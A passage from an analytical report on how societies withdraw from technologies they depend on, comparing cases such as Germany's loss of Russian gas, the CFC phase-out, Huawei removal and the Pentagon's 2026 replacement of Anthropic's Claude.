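Russia itself then cut off the supply. In June 2022 it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main direct pipeline, to 40 percent of capacity. It later cut the flow to 20 percent and stopped it completely on 31 August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later. Germany had feared a cutoff since February, but only about eleven weeks passed between the first large reduction and the last delivery.

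Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) reviewed the forecasts after the winter in *The Power of Substitution*. Moll and Schularick had helped write the optimistic forecast, so they were partly assessing their own work. They found that German GDP grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures can't be compared directly with the forecasts, which measured the loss against a Germany that still had Russian gas. But the 12 percent forecast could only have been right if the economy would have grown by about 12 percent without the cutoff, which is not credible.

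Germany replaced much of its Russian gas with imports from other countries, including American LNG that arrived through Dutch terminals. It opened its own first LNG terminal in December 2022. It also used about 20 percent less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years. Industry cut its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent.

Germany could probably have stopped buying Russian gas in the spring, when heating demand was about to fall anyway, though it would have had a much smaller reserve if something else had gone wrong. Those who had wanted to keep buying could still argue that the extra months saved the country, because Germany used them to fill its gas stores. Moll and colleagues tested this argument by subtracting all the Russian gas that arrived from April to August. If consumption had stayed the same, the stores would have been about 25 percent full at the end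 of the following winter, instead of about 65 percent.

### Why a little substitution matters so much

The harm from losing an input depends mostly on how easily users can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.05 and gas becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to other inputs, firms cut their use of gas relative to those inputs by only about half a percent.

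Moll and colleagues begin with a very simple economy that makes everything from gas and "other inputs", such as labour and machines. If output is normally 1, its level after a cut is

Y = [α × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where g is the fraction of the gas that remains and α is the share of gas in total spending, about 1 percent in Germany. With a 20 percent cut and σ = 0.05, this becomes

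Y = [0.01 × 0.8^(−19) + 0.99]^(−1/19) ≈ 0.973,

a loss of 2.7 percent. If σ is exactly zero, each product needs a fixed amount of gas, so a fifth of the country's workers and machines have nothing to do and output falls by 20 percent. A tiny amount of flexibility therefore removes most of the damage.

The same formula gives a very different answer for a much larger cut.

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss from 20% less gas | Loss from 55% less gas |
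|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The formula is too crude to predict what would have happened if Germany had lost 55 percent of its gas and found none elsewhere. But it suggests that the result depended on two kinds of substitution. Other suppliers limited the shortfall to about 20 percent, and firms and households could adapt to that. Without spare gas on the world market, the forecasts of ruin might have been much closer to the truth.

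An economy can also be more flexible than its individual plants. A glassmaker with a gas furnace may be unable to switch fuels quickly, so the engineers who said that substitution was impossible were often right about their own plants. But the country can import glass, and a chemical company can buy ammonia from abroad instead of making it from gas, so other factories still get what they need. Moll and colleagues found that production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 percent, while industrial production as a whole hardly changed.

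Time helps too. Some German glassmakers did switch their furnaces from gas to fuel oil, which they could not have done overnight.

### What the German GDP figures leave out

Critics of the optimistic account say that GDP is the wrong measure. German pay, adjusted for prices, fell more in 2022 than in any year since records began in 1950. The government also announced up to €200 billion of support to hold down energy bills and protect companies, so taxpayers took on part of the cost. People outside Germany suffered too, as European buyers outbid poorer countries for LNG, and Pakistan and Bangladesh had power cuts.

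The damage to industry may also last. In February 2023 BASF announced that it would close one of the two ammonia plants at its main site in Ludwigshafen. Importing ammonia instead protects the companies that use it, but the workers who made it in Germany lose their jobs, and the plant probably won't reopen if gas becomes a little cheaper.

The critics are right that a small dip in GDP understates what people went through. The cutoff's share of that harm is less clear. Russia had been holding back supplies before the war, which had already raised gas prices from below €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to almost €150 that December. But the forecasters who predicted a collapse of the whole industrial economy were wrong, and their warnings helped persuade the government that withdrawal was not feasible. Companies know their own processes best, but they also had a commercial reason to keep cheap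 gas.

### How the world gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard coolants in refrigerators and car air conditioners, and manufacturers also used them in spray cans and foam and to clean electronics. The chemicals seemed ideal because they don't burn and are barely toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. By the mid-1980s an American industry group counted more than $135 billion worth of installed equipment that relied on CFCs.

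Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew and replacements improved, governments tightened it twice, and in 1992 they brought the full phase-out forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer ones paid into a fund to help them. The industrialised countries met a much stricter target than the one they had signed, a little over eight years after the first agreement.

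The phase-out dates applied to making and importing CFCs, so people could keep their existing refrigerators until they wore out. This greatly reduced the cost, because manufacturers had to change only what they sold next. Technicians could recycle old coolant for repairs. Governments also allowed exemptions for essential uses that had no replacement yet, and some asthma inhalers still contained CFCs more than a decade after the main deadline.

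Some CFC substitutes did not yet exist in 1987. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because other propellants were cheap, and many electronics firms could clean circuit boards with water or avoid the need to clean them. Replacing the coolant in refrigerators was harder. Chemical companies had little reason to invest in a more expensive coolant while customers could buy CFCs, but a fixed date for cutting CFCs gave them a market for it. The firms that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, fought regulation for years before supporting an international agreement.

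The Protocol's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out and selling cheap CFCs to everyone else. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them either. Each country that joined made staying out less attractive. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that a government that expected most others to join was therefore better off joining as well. This is the network effect from Arthur's model, but here it helped countries give up a technology.

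Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out almost 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. They kept using refrigerators, though, with different coolants. Many of the new coolants turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to start phasing those down too.

### Sweden changes sides

Sweden drove on the left while its land neighbours, Norway and Finland, drove on the right. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so their drivers sat next to the verge and could not easily see past the vehicle in front. Politicians had been proposing a change since before the Second World War. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 percent voted against it.

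Sweden's parliament nevertheless voted in 1963 to switch to driving on the right in 1967. The number of cars had grown from half a million to 1.5 million in about a decade, and planners expected 2.8 million by 1975. More cars meant more junctions, signs and buses to convert, and more drivers with habits to unlearn.

If the cost of changing sides rose in proportion to the number of cars, it would grow by about 5 percent a year under those forecasts. Waiting a year would then save money only if the government could earn more than 5 percent, after inflation, on the unspent money, and it would mean another year of accidents that the change might have prevented. This calculation somewhat overstates the growth in cost, because most cars needed little alteration. But delay did make the job bigger, and the 1955 voters had no reason to consider the added cost to later drivers.

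The government used the four years to rebuild junctions, put up covered signs, and buy or convert thousands of buses so that their doors opened onto the pavement. Stockholm gave up most of its trams. Early on Sunday 3 September 1967, the few vehicles allowed on the roads stopped, crossed to the right-hand side and waited until 5 a.m. to drive on. The change cost about 628 million kronor, or $120 million at the time.

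After Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, accidents fell at first, probably because people drove with unusual care, and later returned to normal. Like the ARPANET's operators in 1983, the Swedish government controlled the network and could make everyone switch at once. Nobody had to invent anything, and the roads were just as useful afterwards. A majority of voters had rejected the change twelve years earlier, which showed that they didn't want to switch, not that they couldn't.

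### Taking Huawei out of British networks

Replacing one supplier's equipment can take far longer than switching the side of the road a country drives on. BT and Vodafone told the UK Parliament that the Chinese company Huawei supplied about two-thirds of the radio equipment in BT's 4G network and a third of Vodafone's. Much of BT's new 5G equipment came from Huawei too, because operators built 5G on top of their 4G networks.

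After American sanctions in 2020 stopped Huawei from using chips based on American technology, British security officials concluded they could no longer vouch for its products. According to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), ministers decided that July to ban purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after December and to require all Huawei equipment to be removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

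That gave operators almost seven and a half years. BT had said it needed at least five years and ideally seven, and Vodafone had asked for at least five, according to TelecomLead's *Vodafone and BT need five years to remove Huawei equipment*. The minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, expected the restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure* also reports that he warned a faster timetable would raise the risk of disruption to mobile networks. He accepted years more exposure to a supplier he considered risky in order to keep phones working.

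Some interim deadlines slipped. Operators were supposed to remove Huawei equipment from the network core, which routes calls and data and checks who is using the network, by January 2023. The government extended this to the end of 2023 because delays from the pandemic and global supply chains could have led to outages at a few operators, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). BT also missed the new deadline, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024). City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m* reports that BT's security and networks chief put the company's cost at £500 million.

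By March 2026 BT had removed Huawei equipment from all of its 5G radio network and most of its 4G network, its technology chief said in The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). This took a little under six years, well within the company's forecast. Ericsson and Nokia, the two main European suppliers, replaced Huawei.

Replacing Huawei equipment may have left customers with slower service. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reports a connectivity specialist's view that the replacement work has held back 5G in London. This is one company's analysis, and other problems in London, such as crowded sites, could also slow its networks.

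Outsiders cannot easily tell how the other operators are doing. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, was asked in 2026 for a list of breaches, it replied that it did not hold one and that the responsible ministry would hold one (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). The final deadline is still a year away.

### The American removal

The United States told mostly small and rural carriers to remove equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and promised to pay for it. Congress created the programme in a 2019 law and provided $1.9 billion, but the carriers' approved estimates came to $4.98 billion. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved applications in 2022, carriers therefore received only 39.5 percent of their approved amounts (FCC, 2026).

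The rules gave each carrier one year from its first payment to finish the work. Many couldn't order a whole network with two-fifths of the money, and the FCC extended their deadlines repeatedly. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024. The FCC made new payments on 8 May 2025, which gave most carriers until 8 May 2026.

More than half missed that date too. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), carriers had certified by mid-June that the work was complete for 53 of 126 applications, or 42 percent. In their latest updates, about 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, about 15 percent reported labour shortages, and a similar share reported bad weather. Some were also waiting for permits to work on federal land.

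The FCC granted 26 extensions of up to six months and said it did not plan to give more (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*). It later granted four more, of three to six months (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). One carrier, Copper Valley Wireless, was still asking for four extra months at the end of July (FCC notice, 2026).

Carriers were waiting for money before 2025, so the period since then is better evidence of how long the work takes. Even with full funding and replacement products on the market, most of these companies needed more than a year, including many that had started earlier. British operators had more than seven years and much larger engineering teams. Both governments also let the old equipment run until the new equipment was ready, so the overruns prolonged the security risk but did not cut off whole networks.

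## Is there a common threshold?

If withdrawal stops being realistic at some level of dependence or replacement time, comparing past cases should reveal that level. For example, small American phone companies missed a one-year deadline to replace equipment even though rival suppliers already sold alternatives, while Sweden moved every driver to the other side of the road on the planned day.

### Thirteen cases side by side

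A dash means that no sound number exists.

| Case | Dependence | Replacement time | Warning time | Tolerable interruption | Ready substitute | Who had to act together | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank's old core systems | Near total | About 5 years | Chosen by the bank | — | Yes | One bank | Replaced |
| TSB's rented platform | Near total | About 3 years | 2 years 4 months, by choice | 1 day | Yes | TSB, its owner and Lloyds | Replaced, with 8 months of disruption |
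| Seven old US federal systems | — | — | No binding date | — | — | One agency each | Still running in 2025 |
| IPv4 | About 80% of user–website pairs | — | No general date | — | Yes, but incompatible | Most of the world's networks | Still in use |
| ARPANET's old protocol | — | About 19 months | 14 months | — | Yes | 200 to 250 computers, under one operator | Removed |
| Credit Suisse | — | — | Almost none | A weekend | One buyer | Swiss and foreign authorities | Merged, not closed |
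| First Republic | — | Hours | Almost none | A weekend | One buyer | Regulators and JPMorgan | Closed |
| Japan's reactors | 30% of electricity | Almost none for most output | 14 months, with no set date | — | Mostly | Power companies and large users | Stopped, then partly restarted |
| Russian gas in Germany | 55% of gas | Under a year | About 11 weeks | — | Partly | Users adapted separately | Given up |
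| CFCs in industrialised countries | — | About 8 years | About 8 years | — | Partly | Most governments | Phased out |
| Driving on the left in Sweden | All driving | 4 years | 4 years | Hours | Yes | All road users, under one government | Ended |
| Huawei in BT's network | Two-thirds of 4G radio equipment | Almost 6 years so far | 7½ years | — | Yes | One company | Nearly finished |
| Huawei and ZTE in small US networks | — | Over a year for most | 1 year, then extended | — | Yes | Each carrier separately | Under half complete by mid-2026 |

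The tolerable interruption column has the fewest entries, with figures for only four of the thirteen cases. Three of those are banks, which have to plan for a sudden closure or outage.

### Sorting the cases

Dependence alone does not separate the technologies people gave up from those they kept. Sweden gave up driving on the left when every driver did it, and two banks replaced systems that held nearly all their customers' accounts. A limit of 70 percent would misclassify these cases, though it would correctly put IPv4 above the line and Japan's reactors, Russian gas and BT's Huawei equipment below it.

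The percentages also depend on the total they are measured against. Russia supplied 55 percent of Germany's gas. That gas made up roughly 14 percent of Germany's energy and a little over half a percent of its total spending. All three figures are reasonable measures of dependence, so an analyst using a 20 percent threshold could class the same withdrawal as impossible or easy, depending on the figure chosen.

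Replacement time alone doesn't give a common threshold either. Completed withdrawals took hours, four years and eight years. Where people kept the technology, there is no replacement time to compare because nobody finished replacing it (statisticians call such data censored). Entering "more than thirty years" for IPv4 would only measure how long network owners chose to wait.

Combining dependence with replacement time gives the loss from an immediate stop. If BT had switched off two-thirds of its 4G radio equipment in July 2020 and replaced it evenly over the next 68 months, the loss would have been about 0.67 × 68 / 2, or 23 months of normal service. This estimate is very rough because it treats a share of the equipment as a share of the service. BT's customers lost far less than that, because BT kept the old equipment on until the new equipment was ready. A high figure identifies technologies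 that nobody can switch off immediately, but people can still withdraw many of them over several years.

The working model fits the cases better because it adds warning time and tolerable interruption. Replacement took longer than the available time on the ARPANET, where some sites lost their connections, and in small American networks, where the regulator kept extending the deadline. It fit within that time in Sweden and at BT. The model therefore separates smooth withdrawals from troubled ones fairly well, although some of the troubled ones were still completed.

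This success is partly circular. The British government set its Huawei deadline after the phone companies said how long they needed, and Sweden chose a date that left time to rebuild its junctions. TSB's three years include the disruption the model is supposed to predict.

There are also two awkward exceptions:

- Germany's warning time was much shorter than the time it took to arrange new supplies, yet it coped with stored gas and lower consumption. Counting that lower level as "acceptable" saves the model, but only with hindsight.
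- Credit Suisse could have reopened on the Monday under the regulator's plan, so it apparently met the condition, yet the Swiss authorities still chose a merger.

The technologies and institutions that stayed did so for different reasons. Nobody could order the end of IPv4, American agencies faced no binding date, and the Swiss authorities feared the consequences of their own plan. A single number is unlikely to fit all three cases.

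A ready substitute looks like a more useful threshold than either percentage or time, but the decision to withdraw a technology partly creates the substitute, as it did with the replacements for CFCs. Daniel Rosenbloom, who studies the deliberate decline of polluting industries, has argued that promoting innovation and promoting decline must work together, according to the Munk School's *Intentional decline and the pursuit of decarbonization* (2020).

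### A larger comparison

Energy researchers have compared many more cases. In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) studied electricity in 105 countries from 1960 to 2018 to see whether any had cut fossil fuels as fast as climate scenarios require. They left out countries using less than 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, where closing a single power station can look like a national transition.

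They measured each ten-year decline as

D = (S1 − S0) / ((T0 + T1) / 2),

where S0 and S1 are the electricity made from the fuel at the start and end of the decade, and T0 and T1 are the country's total supply. If a fuel falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent of an unchanged total, its use has halved, but D is only −2.5 percent. This avoids treating the loss of a minor fuel as a major change.

The researchers found 147 past declines and official pledges faster than 5 percent of total supply per decade. They then focused on 43 past cases in systems larger than 100 TWh, roughly the size of Norway's, because small countries are a poor guide to what a continent can do.

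Fuels declined much faster in small systems than in large ones. In 11 episodes a fuel lost more than 30 percent of total supply within a decade, and ten of them were in systems smaller than 50 TWh. In systems between 100 and 1,000 TWh, British coal declined fastest, losing 30 percent of total supply from 2007 to 2017. In single countries above 1,000 TWh, declines rarely exceeded 10 percent, although the decline of American coal reached 19 percent between 2008 and 2018.

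Since small countries outnumber large ones, a few of them could show extreme results by chance. Vinichenko and colleagues tested for this and concluded that chance was probably not the whole explanation. They think a large system contains more kinds of power station, more regions and more political interests, so one pressure seldom affects the whole system at once. Growing demand also slowed declines, because new power stations had to meet the new demand as well as replace the old fuel.

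Half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C need coal power in Asia to fall faster than in any of the 43 cases. The researchers divided combinations of decline and demand growth into zones with many precedents, few precedents and none, rather than drawing a line between possible and impossible. A separate zone covers the economic collapse of the former Soviet countries. A zone with no precedents means that no large system had declined that fast under those conditions since 1960. That is a warning, but it doesn't prove that such a decline can't happen.

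Even this much larger sample measures only how fast countries did change, and they may have been able to change faster. The measured speed also depends on the starting date chosen. Britain's efforts to weaken its coal industry began in the 1980s, some thirty years before the fastest decline, so an analyst could say the exit took one decade or several.

Rebounds create a similar problem. The main analysis omits 97 declines in which the fuel returned to its earlier level within ten years. Japan's nuclear shutdown would count under this rule because its reactors still produce far less than they did before 2011, even though Japan has not given up nuclear power for good.

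### Judging what is feasible

Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, split the question of feasibility into feasibility of what, when and where, and for whom. A single row for IPv4 doesn't distinguish between a company that switches it off on its internal network and a government that wants to end its use worldwide, although these are very different tasks.

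Jewell and Cherp's later paper, *The feasibility of climate action* (2023), defines feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions". It uses a distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues between the inside view, in which planners work through the details of their own project and the obstacles to it, and the outside view, in which they look at how similar projects turned out. The outside view alone would have made TSB's timetable look doubtful, because it allowed less time than any comparable British project had taken.

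It is hard to decide which projects are similar enough to compare. Jewell and Cherp point out that strict matching leaves too few cases for statistics, while loose matching brings in cases that may have little to do with the question. BT's removal of Huawei equipment closely resembles other removals of phone equipment, but there are few of those. Including refrigerators and road traffic enlarges the sample but adds little information about phones.

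Critics also object that historical cases may not reveal what caused an outcome, and that the future will differ from the past. Jewell and Cherp reply that past changes also benefited from strong policies and falling costs, but opposition and practical limits often cancelled these out. Anyone who expects faster change now should therefore explain why the balance between these forces will be different. This reply is good when the new case belongs to a familiar kind, but harder to apply when all the past cases are only loosely similar.

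### What a list of cases leaves out

With so few cases, a threshold can easily appear by chance. Suppose that eight cases had complete figures and that people kept the technology in two of them. A characteristic with no influence on the outcome would still rank those two together at the top or bottom one time in fourteen. An analyst who tried six unrelated characteristics of this kind would have about a 36 percent chance of finding at least one that sorted the cases perfectly. The thirteen cases here have many missing figures, so a neat cut-off would have deserved suspicion.

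Researchers also tend to study famous cases. Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, in *Phase-out*, examined 870 papers on more than 120 phase-out targets, from lead to battery cages for hens, and found that researchers strongly favoured well-known targets or individual cases. Some of the targets were only proposals that no government had adopted. The number of papers is therefore weak evidence of how often withdrawal works.

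Easy withdrawals probably attract the least attention, so a history made up of struggles would make heavily used technologies seem harder to withdraw than they are. Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014), in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, argue that people abandon technologies more often than expected, but that researchers know little about how they do it. Their example is the traditional light bulb, which was still the most common kind in European homes when the EU began to phase it out in 2009. The phase-out started with 100-watt bulbs and finished in September 2012. The change was cheap and fairly easy, and both the lighting industry and environmentalists supported it.

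Larger datasets are starting to appear. In *Decline by design*, Newell, Trencher and colleagues (2025) collected 233 policies for reducing carbon-intensive technologies and activities in ten high-emitting countries. Stricter, faster and broader policies had larger estimated effects on emissions. This is useful evidence about policy design, but the dataset covers policies, not completed withdrawals.

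Estimates of replacement times often come from people with an interest in the answer. Companies that want to keep a technology have a reason to overstate them, as German industry did when it forecast ruin without Russian gas. Managers who want a project approved may understate them, and TSB's owner expected large savings from an early move. BT's forecast has been about right, but its deadline was even longer, so its progress doesn't show whether it could have done the work in four years under greater pressure.

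Some supposedly impossible withdrawals were never tried. If Russia had kept selling gas, Germany would probably still be listed among the countries that could not do without it. Switzerland never used its plan for Credit Suisse, and no one has forced an end to IPv4. Either might have gone better or much worse than people feared.

The end of a technology can also be hard to date. According to *Killing the coal*, a study of ending coal power, most parts of a technology usually disappear gradually and never completely. Countries still allow the insecticide DDT, for instance, for controlling disease-carrying insects after banning its use in farming. In Koretsky and Stegmaier's 2023 collection *Technologies in Decline*, Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom note that scientists had known about the dangers of leaded petrol since the 1920s. Strong evidence accumulated in the 1970s, and the last filling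 stations stopped selling it in 2021. The withdrawal took about a century if counted from the 1920s, or about fifty years if counted from the 1970s, and many countries finished much sooner.

In the same collection, Bruno Turnheim argues that lock-in is neither permanent nor inevitable, and that established systems rarely lose their position because of a single pressure. He recommends process tracing, which follows the order of events within one case to find out what led to what. For Credit Suisse, the order of events shows that lack of preparation can't fully explain the merger. No ranking by size or replacement time would have revealed that.

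### A threshold or a rising cost?

A cost that rises smoothly can still look like a threshold if it rises steeply enough. The simple formula that Moll and colleagues used for German gas shows how. Working it through for several cuts, with two values for the elasticity of substitution, gives these losses:

| Cut in gas supply | Loss of output, elasticity 0.05 | Loss of output, elasticity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
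| 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 24% | 7.3% |

With the lower elasticity, losing 20 percent of the gas is unpleasant and losing 30 percent is a disaster, but there is no distinct threshold between the two. A government willing to lose 5 percent of output could manage without about 24 percent of the gas with the lower elasticity and about 37 percent with the higher one. Its limit depends on how flexible users are and how much harm it will accept, so the same percentage would be wrong for another country or fuel.

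Flexibility and tolerance can both change. Jewell and Cherp (2020) describe political feasibility as a space bounded by costs and capacities, and note that costs may fall and capacities may grow. Delay can therefore make a withdrawal easier, though in Sweden it made the job bigger.

Some limits are sharp. A bank that can cope with one day offline has a serious problem on the second, and the Swiss authorities would have lost their preferred option if UBS had refused to buy Credit Suisse. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, one extra adopter can settle which technology wins the market. But these limits occur in different places and have different causes, so finding one would not help much in finding another.

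Overall, the cases fit a pattern in which withdrawal gets harder, with occasional sharp increases, better than they fit a common threshold of dependence or replacement time. The evidence is too thin to rule out a threshold within a narrower group, such as banks of similar size in one country. Testing for one would require several attempted withdrawals on both sides of the proposed threshold, including some that failed, and governments understandably avoid such experiments.

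## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn?

People have lost access to AI systems they were using, sometimes for an hour and sometimes permanently. Governments ordered some of these withdrawals, companies chose others, and technical faults caused the rest. Each gives some evidence of how much users depended on the system, but the result depends heavily on what alternatives they had in the meantime.

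### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, refused to let the US military use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for all lawful purposes. In response, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth gave the military six months to remove the products (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, 27 February 2026).

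The Pentagon meant to keep using AI, so this was a change of supplier. It had signed contracts worth $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI the previous July. But Claude was the only leading model on its classified networks, partly because it was the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which the military relied on heavily. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

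The military used Claude mainly to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports, a source told CBS News. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used it more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It ran on top of existing software and could not issue weapons commands. That probably made it easier to remove than a system that runs a whole process by itself.

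### How long people thought it would take

Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026), published just before the order, reported two forecasts from people familiar with the dispute. After the ban, Joe Saunders, the chief executive of a government contractor, gave Reuters a third for a story in Air Force Times.

| What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|
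| Get an equally powerful tool onto classified networks | 3 months or longer |
| Replace the capability | 12 months or longer |
| Certify a new system in place of an existing one | 12 to 18 months |

On 10 September, a little over six months after the order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as expecting to finish by the end of the month. On 11 October Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the replacements include models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

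If both men are right, the whole job took at most seven and a half months, so the longer forecasts were too pessimistic. But Saunders was describing a new system, while much of the Pentagon's work involved putting a new model into software it already had. The removal was also far faster than taking Huawei's equipment out of British phone networks, where engineers had to visit the masts.

The date is less clear for Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting and one of the military's most important uses of Claude. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" but gave no date. On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) still described the speed of Maven's transition as unsettled. The Pentagon had been testing rival models with 25 heavy users since early March. An early summer switch would fit both accounts and be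 close to the three-month forecast, but this estimate relies on a statement by the official in charge.

### Why the deadline moved

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then gave everyone 180 days from 6 March, until 2 September. In April she issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

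Passing the order down took up much of the warning time. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, telling them to remove everything by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first learned of the date from that notice had only 54 days to comply, out of the seven months between Hegseth's announcement and the final deadline.

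Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. A company may buy software from a supplier that relies on another company's AI, and the software may not show this. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, doubted that firms could be sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that Turner expected a flurry of requests for exemptions.

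Davies kept the power to grant those exemptions herself. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a unit had to show that its work was critical to national security and had no viable alternative, and submit a plan for limiting the risk. Alper adds that officials were to remove the technology from the most sensitive systems first, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. The exemptions offered relief to units that had no replacement, much as the extra months did for some ARPANET sites in 1983.

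### Recertification, retraining and resistance

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take one model out and install another. But every replacement needed security reviews before it could be used on a classified network, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon could take months. Defense One's sources said that operators would also have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models, change how they shared information with intelligence agencies, and check that the new models performed as expected.

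Parts of Maven also needed rebuilding. Its developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of its prompts and workflows (automated chains of tasks). A workflow tuned to one model may fail with an equally capable model that interprets the same instructions differently.

Users had also adapted to Claude, learning by trial and error which prompts worked badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Early in the transition, people would still be checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones, and the heaviest users had the most to relearn.

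Many staff didn't want to change. Reuters found some deliberately delaying, partly because they were still building workflows with Claude. One official said staff had gone back to doing some tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Excel. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

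That was a reasonable gamble, because Anthropic was challenging the designation in court, and a ruling against the government could have forced agencies to undo their work. It also shows a weakness in counting warning time from the day of an announcement, since six months' notice is less useful if the people who must act expect the order to be reversed. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, four days before the deadline.

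### Did the removal do any harm?

Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Michael said the change had "been great". He said troops using Maven much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either.

Both men had reasons to say so. Michael led the negotiations that collapsed, and disruption would have reflected badly on that decision. Palantir has Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion, and Sankar said in his interview that the ability to choose and switch models was driving its commercial growth, so a painless replacement was good advertising. Fortune (2026) had called the dispute a direct operational threat to Palantir because its platform depends on access to the best models.

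The people who predicted trouble weren't neutral either, since staff and contractors who had built their work around Claude had an interest in keeping it. One contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, but that contractor also considered Claude the best model. All these comments concern different months, and the competing models improved over that time.

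One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. Most of that difference may come from restrictions on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. Giving the official Claude on that platform, under the same restrictions, might have helped very little.

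The Pentagon has not released a comparison of the speed and accuracy of the same work before and after the change, which would be a proper test of the claim that there was no operational impact. The claim is plausible in a narrow sense, because Claude stayed in use after the ban, during the war with Iran, while its replacements were being prepared. A phased removal like this is meant to avoid a gap between systems. It is still unknown whether analysts missed more, worked more slowly or had to check more, none of which would necessarily stop an operation.

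### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

In the second American case, the government gave almost no notice. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, a more capable system for cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

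CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. The difficulty was telling which users were foreign. An internet address suggests where a user is, but Americans can log in from abroad and foreigners can log in from the United States. Many people also reach a model through another company's app, so its developer may know nothing about them. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* says that Anthropic could not reliably restrict access by nationality in real time.

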